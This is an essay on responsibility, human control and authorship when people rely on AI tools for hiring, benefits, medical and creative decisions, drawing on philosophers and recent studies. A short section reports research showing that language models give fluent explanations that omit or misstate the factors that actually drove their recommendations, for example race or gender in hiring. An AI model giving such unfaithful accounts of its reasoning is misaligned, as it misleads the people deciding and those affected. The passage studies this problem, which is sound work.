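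Thresholds are the clearest case. Suppose a developer has to decide how likely cancer must be before a tool labels a mole "potentially cancerous". Let *p* be the probability of cancer, *m* the harm of missing a cancer and *f* the harm of a false alarm. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *f* if the tool labels the mole and *p* × *m* if it doesn't. Labelling therefore does less expected harm whenever *p* is greater than *f* / (*f* + *m*).

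A developer who thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm should set the tool to flag moles with at least a 5% chance of being cancerous, while one who thinks it is four times as bad should set the threshold at 20%. Only the first tool would flag a mole with a 10% chance, and a doctor who saw only whether the mole was flagged would not know that anyone had made this trade-off.

Categories and data involve similar choices. Zeiser cites a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru, who found that commercial systems for classifying gender made the most mistakes on the faces of darker-skinned women, largely because of unrepresentative training data. The data may have been unrepresentative through carelessness rather than deliberate judgement. But whoever corrects it has to decide which kinds of human diversity it should represent and how to count them, and there is no neutral way to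 do this.

An omission can matter as much as anything a tool reports. In the benefits office, a descriptive tool might have a field for medical evidence but none for statements by relatives. It would accurately report that the latest evidence was eight months old. An officer who relied on this report would adopt a judgement about what counts as evidence without noticing there was one to make.

Zeiser regards value judgements as part of a person's character, including how sure they want to be before they act and how much care they take not to disadvantage anyone. Someone who relies on a descriptive tool hands over some of these judgements, so ownership of the resulting decision is a matter of degree.

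In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* (2025), Dina Babushkina, a philosopher at the University of Twente, asks what a conscientious user should do about this. She describes AI as a plug that takes over part of a person's deliberation. In her example, you will adopt an animal if it is a dog, but you can't see it and have only a classifier's estimate of the probability that it is one. The classifier has a high reported success rate but, unknown to you, it relies on snow, like the one that sorted wolves from huskies.

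Babushkina thinks the literature on responsibility has concentrated too much on blame, which a person can be ready to accept without doing anything to prevent the harm. A user deciding whether to adopt an animal that a classifier has labelled a dog could ask who will be to blame if it turns out to be a wolf, or how to avoid bringing a wolf home. A responsible user has a duty to assess whether the output is a good reason to act before acting on it. "I thought it was a dog" explains the adoption without justifying it. If the user has no good reason to trust the classifier on this animal, they don't yet have enough information to decide, and should either look for confirmation or admit that they are taking a risk.

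Babushkina goes further and says that nobody should use AI in decisions without another way of checking the truth, because nothing guarantees a correct answer in a new case. That is too strict, since a vet's opinion comes with no guarantee either. Requiring users to know how their tool tends to fail is more reasonable. Her test also works best for facts. A vet could settle whether the animal is a wolf, but Susan has no comparable expert to tell her whether she gave team spirit the right weight.

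### What Herbert would need to know

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also conclude that people need insight into the systems that advise them, but they start from accountability. Of Herbert, who rejected April on the advice of an accredited but biased hiring system, they argue as follows:

1. People are directly responsible for an act only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the description that matters morally.
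2. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April. Without an explanation of the system's recommendation, he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her.
3. Herbert is therefore not directly responsible for discriminating against April.

The first premise is a version of the knowledge condition that many philosophers place on responsibility. If someone turns on a light and an unforeseeable fault causes this to electrocute a neighbour, they are responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Herbert might still be indirectly responsible if his ignorance were his own fault, but the accreditation rules this out.

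An explanation would change Herbert's situation even if it never mentioned race. It might show that the recommendation depended heavily on April's university, hobbies and postcode. Herbert could then notice that the university is historically Black and check how the system rated similar candidates. He would need to know that such details can stand in for race, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge.

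In a fuller version of the story, Herbert has read the ten best applications himself and put April in his top three. She has relevant experience, excellent grades from Yale and work experience abroad, and she speaks a foreign language. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so he can't weigh the system's reasons against his own, and his decision will be arbitrary either way.

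Baum and colleagues draw a dilemma from this. When the system agrees with Herbert, it adds nothing to his decision. When it disagrees and his own reasons are inconclusive, an unexplained recommendation undermines the responsibility he was there to bear. The first claim seems too strong. Herbert doesn't know in advance whether the system will agree with him, and agreement from a reliable second judge is a good reason to be more confident. Even unexplained disagreement could help him choose which files to reread. Baum and colleagues concede that a known track record would sometimes settle the matter, but point out that one is hard to establish for a task like finding the best applicant.

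They argue that Herbert needs the kind of explanation colleagues give each other, in terms of reasons. They count a piece of information as a system's reason if it plays the right part in producing the recommendation, whether or not the system is aware of anything. The explanation should let Herbert find out whether he and the system differ about the facts or about how to weigh them. If the system has classed April as inexperienced, he can check her CV, but the CV won't settle a disagreement about how much experience matters.

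The distinction matters in their most elaborate example, in which April got into Yale because her mother paid a bribe. The system gives no credit for the degree and also counts the bribe against April, as a sign of poor integrity. Herbert, who in this version has few scruples, agrees about the degree but likes the bribe, because it suggests a rich and well-connected family. If he learned only that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, he couldn't tell whether the bribe had cancelled a point in her favour, counted against her, or both. He needs to know the role and weight of each reason. He may then hire April for a bad reason, but he will be responsible for doing so.

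### Whether explanation is necessary

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps. They use the word in a basic sense, meaning that a user can study how a system mathematically turns its inputs into outputs. Such an explanation may be available only afterwards, to a few specialists with plenty of time. It may also leave unsolved the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that no single person seems to be at fault.

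They think explainability is unnecessary because people can be culpable for using a system that they know they don't understand. A commander who deploys an unpredictable weapon and kills civilians can't plead that it was unpredictable, since the commander knew that beforehand. The same goes for a car company's manager who puts an unpredictable vehicle on public roads. Joshua Brand, a researcher at Télécom Paris, instead calls explainable AI a necessary input to meaningful human control, because it allows people to justify what they do.

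The examples of the commander and the manager show that someone can be to blame without an explanation, but not that anyone made the particular judgement behind the harm. If Herbert's employer had knowingly bought an opaque and untested hiring system, April could blame the employer for recklessness, but she still couldn't ask anyone why her experience counted for so little. Baum and colleagues want someone to be directly responsible for the rejection itself, and Zeiser wants the rejection to be somebody's judgement. Both aims require insight into the recommendation, even if blame does not.

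Explanations can also mislead the people affected by a decision. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that explanations produced after a decision can create the impression that those people have meaningful control over the system. April, for example, may learn exactly why she lost the job but have no more power over her next application than before.

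### Advisers and institutions

People relied on each other's values long before software existed. Susan might ask a colleague to draw up the shortlist, and that person would also have views about workaholics. Zeiser grants that everyone has to rely on the judgement of scientists and other witnesses, but suggests that machine learning is different because developers make many value judgements in building a system, some by intuition rather than a formal method.

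This difference is small, because a colleague's hunches have no formal method behind them either. It matters more that Susan knows her colleague. She may have noticed that he overrates people from his old university, and she can ask him why he left someone out. A ranking from a consultant she had never met, who gave no reasons, would leave much the same gap as the software's. The attributability gap therefore depends on whether the person deciding can find out what the adviser values, whether the adviser is a human or a machine. Babushkina makes a related point about habits and stereotypes. They also shape decisions from within, but we remain answerable for them because we can examine and revise them.

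A more serious difficulty is that many people are not supposed to decide by their own values. An applicant for a disability benefit should not do better because her officer admires family carers. Customisation looks like a bad remedy here, because if each officer could set the weight given to relatives' statements, two people with identical claims could get different answers depending on which officer handled them.

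Zeiser has a partial answer, because Susan chooses on behalf of her company and her decisions express her character as a recruiter. An officer could likewise accept the agency's values as the right ones for an officer to apply, and understand them well enough to see what they imply for a particular file. An officer who conscientiously applied a rule they thought was wrong would not fully own the result. That seems right, because the officer could fairly tell the applicant that the rule was the agency's.

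But then someone at the agency needs to have adopted the rule. If the model gives relatives' statements little weight because of a pattern in old files, the officer is applying values that no one with authority chose. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a related danger in public bodies, where AI can shift discretion towards IT experts and data analysts, often in private companies, whose work is harder for the public to scrutinise. For officials, Zeiser's condition should be amended to require that someone entitled to set the values behind a decision has endorsed them, and that the official understands them.

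### Stated reasons and real ones

A language model can supply fluent reasons for any recommendation, but these may not give Susan and Herbert all the insight they need. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what led to the output, and an explanation can be convincing without being faithful. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, warns that a model's explanations need not reflect the factors that drove its decision. The audit checks whether stated reasons are consistent with the applicant's CV. Consistency is a weaker property than faithfulness, because a reason can be true of an applicant and have played no part in the ranking.

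*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that did not. Its example is a question about whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman is better qualified to be a nurse, with a short, kind description of each. The answer favours the woman by 74% to 26%. If the model then praised her problem-solving skills, but her age or sex had also influenced the answer, the explanation would be incomplete, and a recruiter would find no false statement in it.

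*Walk the Talk?* (2025) put similar questions to GPT-3.5, an already old model. Each question paired a social stereotype with weak evidence about the candidates, so the model could cite that evidence to rationalise a biased choice. A second model then recorded whether GPT-3.5's explanations implied that skills, age or gender had influenced the choice. Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires comparing a record like this with what actually changes the model's answers.

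*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) put a language model in the recruiter's place to measure what changes its answers, using the kind of experiment that labour economists use to study human recruiters. The model gave very little weight to gender or ethnicity as such. Yet its scores varied with candidates' perceived gender and ethnicity, which suggests that it used them to infer competence. Inspecting a list of weights may therefore not be enough for Susan. She might see that gender had almost no weight, approve the list, and never learn that gender was affecting her shortlist through the model's estimates of competence.

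The wording of an explanation can reflect values too. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two equally qualified candidates, one with a stereotypically white man's name and one with a stereotypically Black woman's name. A system rejects both, but gives him specific advice and encouragement and her a single curt sentence. Susan might stand by both rejections and still feel that the letters don't reflect her values.

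An unfaithful explanation could leave Herbert worse off than no explanation. Suppose the system correctly reports that April has less experience than the other candidates, but her race decided the ranking. Herbert checks her CV, sees that she does have less experience and stops being suspicious. To prevent this, Baum and colleagues require explanations to cite information that actually contributed to the recommendation. They suggest building a simpler model that imitates the complex one for similar cases, and explaining the simpler model instead. But this can help Herbert detect the bias only if the simpler model reproduces it.

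Unlike Herbert, Susan can treat the system's reasons as arguments, much as a judge treats a barrister's, without caring what really produced them. If she reads the applications, considers the arguments and finds that they support Ana by her own standards, the choice of Ana is hers. Whether the explanation is faithful then matters much less, because her ownership comes from her own assessment. But this doesn't give her ownership of the decisions on the 290 applications she never opened.

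It also assumes that Susan has standards to judge by. Zeiser describes her as usually looking for diversity and occasionally putting team spirit or specialist skills first, as most sensible people do. Before she compares Ana with Ben, there may be no fact about how much experience she would give up for a given amount of skill. In that case, she would have no weights for a system to match or depart from until she chose.

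## Choices that reasons do not settle

If Susan's values do not yet determine how much skill she would give up for more experience, applying those values won't settle her choice between Ana and Ben. Some philosophers think people author their lives most clearly in choices like this. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of their own life.

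People would have little to author if reasons always supported one option above the rest, because they would only have to find that option and comply. Raz thinks people usually have several options, any of which they could reasonably take or leave, and he calls this "the basic belief". According to Bridges (2023), in *Beyond Rationalism*, this belief matters mainly because it undermines a "rationalist" picture, in which people typically do whatever they think the strongest reason supports. Raz, in *Incommensurability and agency*, contrasts that picture with a "classical" one, in which reasons make some options eligible and the person's will selects among them.

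Kozlovski discusses Raz's example of someone who must choose irrevocably between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Raz thinks that even if neither career is better, nobody could seriously claim that they are worth exactly the same. He calls such options incommensurate.

Other philosophers use a similar word, "incommensurable", for values that have no common unit of measurement. Options can lack a common unit and still be easy to rank. There is no unit of justice, but Kozlovski points out that rejecting immigrants because of their names is plainly less just than using fair quotas. He uses "reasons underdetermination" for choices like the one between law and the clarinet, in which the reasons neither make one option better nor make the two equal.

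### The small-improvement argument

Raz's claim that the two careers are not equal has a well-known argument behind it:

1. Neither the legal career nor the musical one is better for this person.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the same career without it.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than the legal one would also be better than the musical one.
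5. The original careers were therefore not equally good.

When two options really are equal, a small improvement to one makes it the better choice. If two tins of beans are equally good, for example, taking a penny off the price of one makes it the better buy.

Ruth Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) describes a case where ignorance is unlikely to explain why neither option seems better. It answers a sceptic who could say that one career was better all along and the person couldn't tell which. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie, and neither tastes better to them. Whipped cream improves the pie, but they still don't find it tastier than the sorbet. They can hardly be missing information, since they are the authority on how things taste to them right now. The same could be true of a choice between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year.

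Nobody has that kind of authority over how a career will turn out, and Chang only suggests that we might extrapolate from the simpler cases. The choice between the sorbet and the pie shows that reasons can leave a choice open even when no relevant fact is missing, but not how many difficult choices are like this. Ignorance surely explains part of why choosing a career is difficult.

### Parity and commitment

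Chang thinks that the sorbet and the pie are comparable, but in a fourth way that people overlook because they compare values as if they were weights. She calls this relation parity and says that such options are "on a par". She explains it by asking whether the difference between two options favours one of them and whether it is zero.

| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is the difference zero? |
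|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | No |
| Equally good | No | Yes |
| On a par | No | No |

Two options are on a par when they have very different qualities but are roughly similar in overall value. For example, a sorbet is tart and cool and a pie is sweet and warm, so they please in very different ways, but that difference doesn't count in favour of either.

Raz thinks incommensurate options are incomparable, but that it can still be rational to choose between them. If a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it, although Raz denies that wanting something is a reason to have it. Chang objects that if the want is relevant, it should have counted from the start, and the pear was better. If it isn't relevant, bringing it in later changes the question.

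Her own account of how to choose distinguishes "given" reasons, which come from facts outside the person's will, from "will-based" reasons, which the person creates by committing to something. When the given reasons are on a par, someone can commit to a feature of one option, such as the intellectual excitement of a career in philosophy. This gives them a new reason to choose philosophy over law, and they may then have most reason to become a philosopher. Another person with the same given reasons could commit to the financial security of law and have most reason to become a lawyer. Nobody can create a reason to commit murder in this way, because the given reasons have already ruled it out.

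People who don't commit may drift, perhaps by taking the safest job or the one their parents would like. Chang considers drifting rational too, but she thinks people make themselves into particular rational agents through what they do in these choices. Zeiser asks whether a decision reflects values the person already holds, whereas on Chang's account the person may acquire the decisive value while deciding.

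### Picking a sharper standard

Many philosophers explain hard choices by vagueness instead. Suppose Susan's values settle only that experience should count for between 40% and 60% of the total, with skills making up the rest. Ana wins if experience counts for 60%, and Ben wins if it counts for 40%. If Ana's skills score rises from 5 to 5.2, her total at 40% goes only from 6.6 to 6.72, so Ben still wins at that weight with 6.8. The small improvement doesn't settle the choice, just as in the argument about careers, but each permitted weight still gives a complete ranking.

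On this view, it is neither true nor false that Ana is the better candidate, much as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. Susan can settle the matter by arbitrarily picking a sharper standard, such as 55% for experience, a move philosophers call precisification.

Chang replies in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that stipulation settles too little. If Susan stipulates a weight of 55%, it is still an open question whether Ana really is the better candidate, whereas stipulating that the man counts as bald leaves nothing about his baldness to settle.

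Her other objection starts with someone who chooses interior design over banking, and is then offered the same banking job without its annual bonus. This choice is hard too, and they take the job, though it is worse than the one they turned down a moment earlier. No single sharper standard permits both choices, so a defender of the vagueness view has to say that the person made a mistake somewhere. Chang thinks they need not have made one, because hard choices allow people to change course in life. In an imaginary "Easy World", where reason always ranked the options, people would only have to discover the ranking and follow it, and a perfect recommendation system would be all the help they needed.

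Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, draws a more modest conclusion from hard choices. If it is indeterminate which option is best, people may take either without having to create reasons, because it would not be true of any other option that they ought to have taken it. Both sides agree that more calculation will not find a best option. They disagree about whether the person who settles the choice does anything more important than set a cutoff where none was determined.

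### Three ways to track reasons

Kozlovski argues that hard choices expose a gap in meaningful human control. Even a system that tracked every relevant reason, and weighed each as accurately as the facts allow, would have no basis for recommending a career in law over one as a clarinettist. In his view, three proposals for getting systems to track reasons all leave this gap.

The reasons for becoming a lawyer and the reasons for becoming a clarinettist are all good ones. Veluwenkamp's proposal that systems track only normative reasons therefore doesn't help settle the choice, because it excludes only bad reasons.

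Engineers could also specify in advance which moral reasons the system may consider. Kozlovski replies that the permitted reasons can still fail to settle a choice. Excluding more of them might settle it, but then whoever chose the exclusions has made the decision. For example, a hospital system that could not consider pain would recommend every operation that prolonged life.

Finally, Kozlovski criticises Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of proximal and distal reasons. If a reason's place on the scale were a score for its importance, a system could always calculate an answer, but someone would have had to invent the unit of importance. Kozlovski imagines an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages or poor conditions. Commanders have responded to mutinies with anything from negotiation to executions. The officer has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against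 reconciliation, and Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd to calculate the ideal punishment.

This may read too much into the scale, because we can order reasons from proximal to distal without saying how much each one matters. But without scores, giving priority to distal reasons still doesn't settle the choice between a life in law and one in music, because the hopes for each seem equally distal.

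### What the person can say afterwards

Tracing also becomes harder to satisfy if it requires a person to be able to explain the system's recommendation. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear because the banana is creamy. The user asks whether creaminess is better than sweetness. The system replies that it isn't and that there were also good reasons to choose the pear, then repeats that it chose the banana because it is creamy. The user is baffled, because creaminess is a reason to choose the banana but not a reason to prefer it to the pear.

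He thinks such an explanation may be enough for accountability, because it can show that the system did not rely on a bad reason. Answerability is harder to achieve. If a system recommends giving an organ to patient A, and the doctor can cite only A's age or number of children, she hasn't explained why patient B should go without. Attributability may suffer too, because someone who sees good reasons on both sides may feel unable to challenge the system and may just accept its choice.

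This standard is stricter than the one people normally apply to each other. In one of Elson's examples, a nosy neighbour asks why you ordered a takeaway, and you say that cooking would have been healthier but delivery was more convenient. That is a reasonable justification, even though it does not show that convenience outweighed health. If Raz is right that reasons often only make options eligible, there may be no further reason to give, whether a person or a machine made the choice. The doctor's answer is inadequate mainly because her choice leaves someone else, patient B, worse off, whereas the choice of a takeaway mainly affects you.

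### The painful operation

Kozlovski also takes an example from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in which a patient must choose between an operation that prolongs life but causes severe pain and a shorter life without pain. A patient called Elena, for instance, might expect six years with the operation and two without it.

One hospital system counts a year in severe pain as 40% of a pain-free year. That makes the operation worth 2.4 pain-free years and refusing it worth 2, so the system recommends the operation. At 30%, the operation would be worth 1.8, and the system would recommend refusing it. Any percentage from 25% to 50% seems reasonable to Elena, and she can't say which is right. The options aren't equal for her either, because adding two months of life to one of them wouldn't settle her choice.

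If Elena sees only the recommendation, she may think that refusing the operation would be a mistake. If she accepts the operation and her daughter asks why, she can say that it gives her more years, but not why those years were worth the pain. A developer made that judgement by choosing 40%, a figure Elena has never seen.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) explains why automated decision-makers have trouble recognising choices that reasons do not settle. Many combine their objectives into a single score, so one option always ranks higher or the two tie. Others list every option that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Such a list can't separate hard choices from easy ones, because even in an easy choice, such as between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, both options could appear on it.

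Wang suggests running several models that weight the objectives in different permissible ways. The system would recommend an option only if every model selected it, and would otherwise report that the choice was hard. For Elena, a model using 25% would select refusing the operation and one using 50% would select having it, so the system would return both options and report that the reasons do not rank them. A language model could write the same message without this comparison, but Wang doubts that training on human choices would make such labels reliable, because the data rarely show whether a person faced a hard choice, a tie or uncertainty.

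Given both options, Elena might commit to being there while her grandchildren grow up, or to spending her last years free of pain. She might also drift into doing what the surgeon seems to expect. A system that returns both options therefore doesn't guarantee that she will author the decision, but she will know that there is one to make. Someone who prefers the vagueness view should want her to know this too, because if several standards are permissible, Elena has a better claim than the developer to pick the one that determines how much pain she lives with.

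Returning both options has drawbacks. The philosopher Bryce Goodman has argued that systems should make no recommendation in such cases, but Kozlovski warns that this could severely limit their usefulness if such cases are common. Wang adds that a self-driving car would be dangerous if it handed every hard choice back to its driver. A system can also wrongly report that the reasons do not settle a choice. For example, if Elena has already made clear that she could not bear years of severe pain, the system should recommend against the operation.

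### Is commitment just picking?

When Elena commits to spending more time with her grandchildren, the given reasons do not favour that over a life without pain. If she has a further reason for her commitment, then she still had reasons to guide her choice. Otherwise, her commitment looks as arbitrary as tossing a coin.

Elson raises a related worry about created reasons. If I promise you £10, I have a reason to pay because the promise has changed the facts. It is much less clear that I could create a reason to pay you just by willing it. He also rejects Chang's earlier argument that creating reasons best explains why people sensibly keep deliberating after finding their options incommensurate. He kept searching after finding what seemed to be the best travel insurance, because more searching might turn up a better policy and would reassure him. He adds that nobody should deliberate for long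 over two incommensurate bunches of bananas.

He proposes instead that people can change their reasons indirectly by changing their desires, for instance by reflecting on factory farming until they want to eat less meat. This takes time and may not work, but it requires no special power of the will.

Chang can reply that committing differs from picking because the person stands behind what they chose. That difference is real, but it may have little to do with how they selected the option. Elena could choose the operation by tossing a coin and then put herself wholeheartedly behind the longer life. If standing behind an option is what counts, she could also do it after a machine selected the option, as long as she knew that the reasons left the choice open and that she was free to refuse.

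### Learning someone's commitments

If Elena has repeatedly given up comfort to be with her family, a system might avoid the problem by learning from those commitments and predicting that she would choose the operation. But past choices are difficult to interpret. Wang points out that someone who chose Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking it over, and the record of the trip is the same in each case.

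Even a correct interpretation would not bind Elena. On Chang's account, commitments need not depend on the past and do not bind people in the future. You can commit to a life with George, until now only a casual fling, and withdraw that commitment if you can no longer stand behind it. A prediction could still help Elena by reminding her of what she has cared about, and it might be the best available guide if she were unconscious. But while she can decide for herself, it gives her evidence about who she has been, and she remains free to change.

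### Choosing for other people

Elena's choice shapes her own life, but a doctor who has one liver and two patients who need it is choosing for other people. The doctor might commit to favouring parents of young children and so become someone who stands for families. A childless patient could fairly ask why the doctor's self-development should be a reason to deny him the liver.

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) apply Chang's idea to the design of AI systems that affect many people. They argue that hard choices then become political, because the people affected have different interests and unequal power. In a study of American liver transplants that Wang describes, Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of ways of allocating livers and identified those that could not be improved in one respect, such as total deaths or regional fairness, without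 a loss in another. They sensibly left the choice among those to policy-makers.

The benefits agency is in a similar position if reasons don't settle how much a sister's statement should count when medical evidence is missing. Someone with the authority to decide for all applicants has to choose a weight, and the agency has to keep to it until it openly changes the policy. Chang's freedom to change direction is valuable in a person's own life, but an agency that gave relatives' statements more weight on Monday than on Tuesday would treat its applicants unfairly. If an officer meets a file that the policy doesn't settle, the officer can decide it and honestly say that the reasons allowed either answer, but should be ready to decide the next such file the same way.

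## Authorship of texts and works that a machine drafted

Anyone who writes a text has to make many choices that reasons don't settle, such as where to begin and what to leave out. A language model can make all of them in seconds, and the person who asked for the text can then publish it under their own name. That person is the text's principal in Goffman's sense, because they commit themselves to it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is its author.

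In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Klenk (2025) surveys views on who, if anyone, is the author of a work that a machine drafted. Some writers hold that AI systems cannot be authors because they lack intention and understanding. Others conclude that some works have no author, or look for a kind of authorship that fits a person working with a system.

### Works that nobody authored

Philosophers often define artifacts as the intentional products of human activity, which suggests that every artifact has an author. Irmak (2024) argues that generative AI has produced artifacts without authors. Klenk attributes the same view to Nawar, whose 2024 article is about "authorship gaps".

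Someone who types "write a sonnet about autumn" and prints the first result has chosen none of the poem's images or rhymes. The system's developers did not know that anyone would ask for it, and the poets in the training data wrote other poems. The model is also a poor candidate for authorship if authors need purposes of their own. *AI as artist* (2025) ties authorship to intentionality with values-based reasoning, and concludes that current systems lack it. It therefore seems simplest to accept that the sonnet has no author. This matters little, because someone can still be held responsible for publishing it.

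The view is less useful once a person has contributed something. Some contributions are too small to change whether a work has an author, as when a model suggests the title of a person's novel or a person corrects a comma in a model's sonnet. *The distributed authorship of art in the age of AI* places AI-generated works in the middle of a spectrum between human and machine authorship, as the products of a highly distributed process. A spectrum has room for every case, but we still need to know which contributions move a work along it.

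### Senior authors and junior machines

In many scientific fields, a person can count as a senior author by guiding a project, setting its scope and vouching for its integrity, without writing any of the paper. In *Authorship Without Writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that using a language model can, under specific conditions, be analogous to senior authorship, even if the model generates complete drafts. Klenk describes this as co-authorship between a person and a system, but the analogy is about the person's role and does not require the model to be an author.

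In the slides for *Doing ethics with AI*, Earp (2025) says that a model cannot at present be the "junior author", although its role can be analogous to that of one.

The comparison with a senior author suits a researcher who frames the question, sends back weak arguments and stakes their reputation on the result. But the members of a human team share responsibility for a paper. If a reader challenges a measurement, the senior author can ask the junior colleague who made it, and that colleague could lose their job for inventing it. A model can generate a reply but faces no such penalty, so a person who relies on one must be able to answer for everything themselves. The analogy shows that someone can be an author without writing the text, but it doesn't justify the credit that laboratory heads sometimes get for papers they have barely read.

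*AI-Assisted Authorship* (2023), a report from California Polytechnic State University, comes closer to treating the machine as a co-author. It criticises a policy of the journal *Nature* that forbids acknowledging AI writers as authors, and proposes two considerations for deciding when to credit them. The first, continuity, is how substantially the system's contributions carry through to the final product. The second, creditworthiness, is whether a human author would normally earn academic or professional credit for that kind of product.

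Neither consideration affects whether the contributor can answer for the work. Together they are a good reason to tell readers what a system did, but a note in the acknowledgements would do that as well as a byline. A byline is also a reward because it can advance a person's career, and a model doesn't have one.

### Whose reasons shaped the work

Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, argues that human authorship depends on whether a person's judgement and reasons shaped how the work developed. Cao adapts the concept of meaningful human control to creative work, where Cao thinks its main purpose is to preserve people's creative agency and their claim to what they make. The paper starts by rejecting three simpler tests of authorship.

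The amount of manual work is a poor guide to authorship because a person can do a lot of it and contribute very little judgement. Someone can enter dozens of prompts and regenerate a picture all afternoon while only reacting to what the system offers. Someone else may leave nearly all the execution to the system but decide the theme, the structure and what counts as good enough. Cao mentions people who cannot paint but have nuanced observations about the lives they want to depict. They can have the system do the painting and still make the judgements themselves.

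Having the first idea isn't enough for authorship either. If a user asks for a cat in boots and gets one, the system's defaults may still have determined almost everything that distinguishes the picture from others of cats in boots. A creator may also abandon the original goal after an unexpected output, and the finished work can still be theirs.

Making the final selection is not enough either. Picking one picture out of 40 is a real choice, but the system's default style may have determined how the 40 looked, much as the ranking determined which ten applications Susan read.

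Cao's alternative is called dynamic-reflexive tracking. Ordinary tracking works best when people have their reasons beforehand. Creators often find theirs along the way, so Cao sets four conditions on how the reasons develop:

1. Diachronic reason formation: the creator's reasons can form and change during the work, in response to new material and unexpected results.
2. Reflective uptake: the creator can evaluate these changes and accept, reject or reinterpret them, so that the outputs do not simply mould the creator's preferences.
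3. Trajectory efficacy: the changes actually alter later choices and the direction of the work.
4. Contestability and redirection: the creator can reject an output, have that rejection affect what follows, and start in a direction that the system did not offer.

Suppose Nadia asks a model to help with a eulogy for her grandfather. The first draft praises his generosity, which makes her realise that he was not generous. He wrote down every favour he did in a notebook, and the family loved him for it. She now has a reason to write about the notebook that she did not have when she started. She wonders whether the joke is unkind, decides that he would have enjoyed it, and builds the speech around it. The next drafts keep ending on a comforting line about memory, so she asks instead for an ending in which the mourners settle their debts. If she had read the first draft aloud unchanged, the eulogy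 could have described anyone's grandfather. With these changes, she has met all four conditions, even if the model drafted every sentence.

Cao also keeps a minimal version of tracing, in which someone understands the AI's part in the work well enough for the task and can answer for the key choices. Nadia should know whether the model made up any of the anecdotes, but she does not need to know how to train a neural network.

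Trajectory efficacy rules out reasons invented afterwards. If Nadia had accepted the first draft and later told her cousins that its blandness was a tribute to his modesty, that reason would not count, because she thought of it too late to affect the speech. The account does not require creators to put all their reasons into words. A painter who can say only that something is wrong, but who consistently rejects and revises on that basis, can meet the conditions. The reasons can also come from outside, since teachers, markets and traditions have always shaped artists' judgement.

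Text from a model tuned to a writer's earlier work may sound more like them without being more their own. Cao warns of a loop in which a system predicts that someone will prefer what they preferred before, the person accepts the familiar results, and their acceptance becomes more data for the same prediction. But Cao accepts that personalisation can help people express themselves, provided it leaves them room to be surprised and to change direction.

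To help creators examine their own work, Cao adapts questions that venture capitalists ask founders. One is whether another person who entered a similar prompt would get almost the same work. Another is what kind of output the creator would reject even if it were technically impressive. Cao offers the questions as an aid to reflection and not as a strict test, because an articulate person may answer them well without having controlled the work. This caution seems justified, since *Authorship Drift* (2026) reports that earlier studies found differences between people's claims to authorship and their measured contributions. Those findings suggest checking what creators say against their drafts.

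Cao does not claim that dynamic-reflexive tracking is sufficient for authorship, and the work of a good editor shows why it can't be. An editor may discover halfway through what a book is really about, persuade the novelist to cut a third of it and insist on a different ending. The editor's reasons form over time and change the work, but the novelist is still the author. Cao allows for shared authorship, and asks only that people who share the credit be able to explain how their reasons shaped the relevant decisions. It is still unclear how Nadia differs from an editor of machine-written eulogies. The obvious difference between novelist and editor is that the novelist wrote the sentences, but Nadia wrote none of hers, and relying on that difference would bring back the test of manual work.

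### The spanning tree algorithm

These views lead to different conclusions about a recent result in computer science. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. A randomised algorithm could already find one in linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the network. The best deterministic algorithm, which makes no random choices, was very slightly slower. In November 2026, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) presented a deterministic algorithm that also runs in linear time.

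*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes three researchers on how they solved what Aaronson calls a huge problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically the model 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They then carefully verified the result, and simplified and clarified the treatment.

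Irmak's view suggests that the central ideas have no author, because no person had them. The considerations in *AI-Assisted Authorship* favour crediting the model, since the model's ideas appear throughout the final paper and a human who had thought of them would certainly have earned credit. The senior author analogy only partly fits the three researchers. They vouch for the result as a senior author would, but they intervened so little that it is doubtful they guided the project.

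Under Cao's conditions, they also seem not to have authored the main ideas, because their reasons had little effect on the course the model took. But they used judgement to decide which parts of the proof to simplify and how to explain it, and that judgement shaped the published version. They would therefore be credited with authorship of the exposition.

A proof has to be correct whatever its author cares about, but mathematicians still choose which approaches to try, and an AI model can carry out their choices. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) is about the cheapest set of links whose removal splits a network in two, and how much evidence is needed to certify it. Before using AI, the paper's author had proved an upper bound for networks in which every pair of points has a link, with separate arguments for small and large sides of the cut. GPT-6 Astra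 then proved the same bound for general networks, again with a two-case argument.

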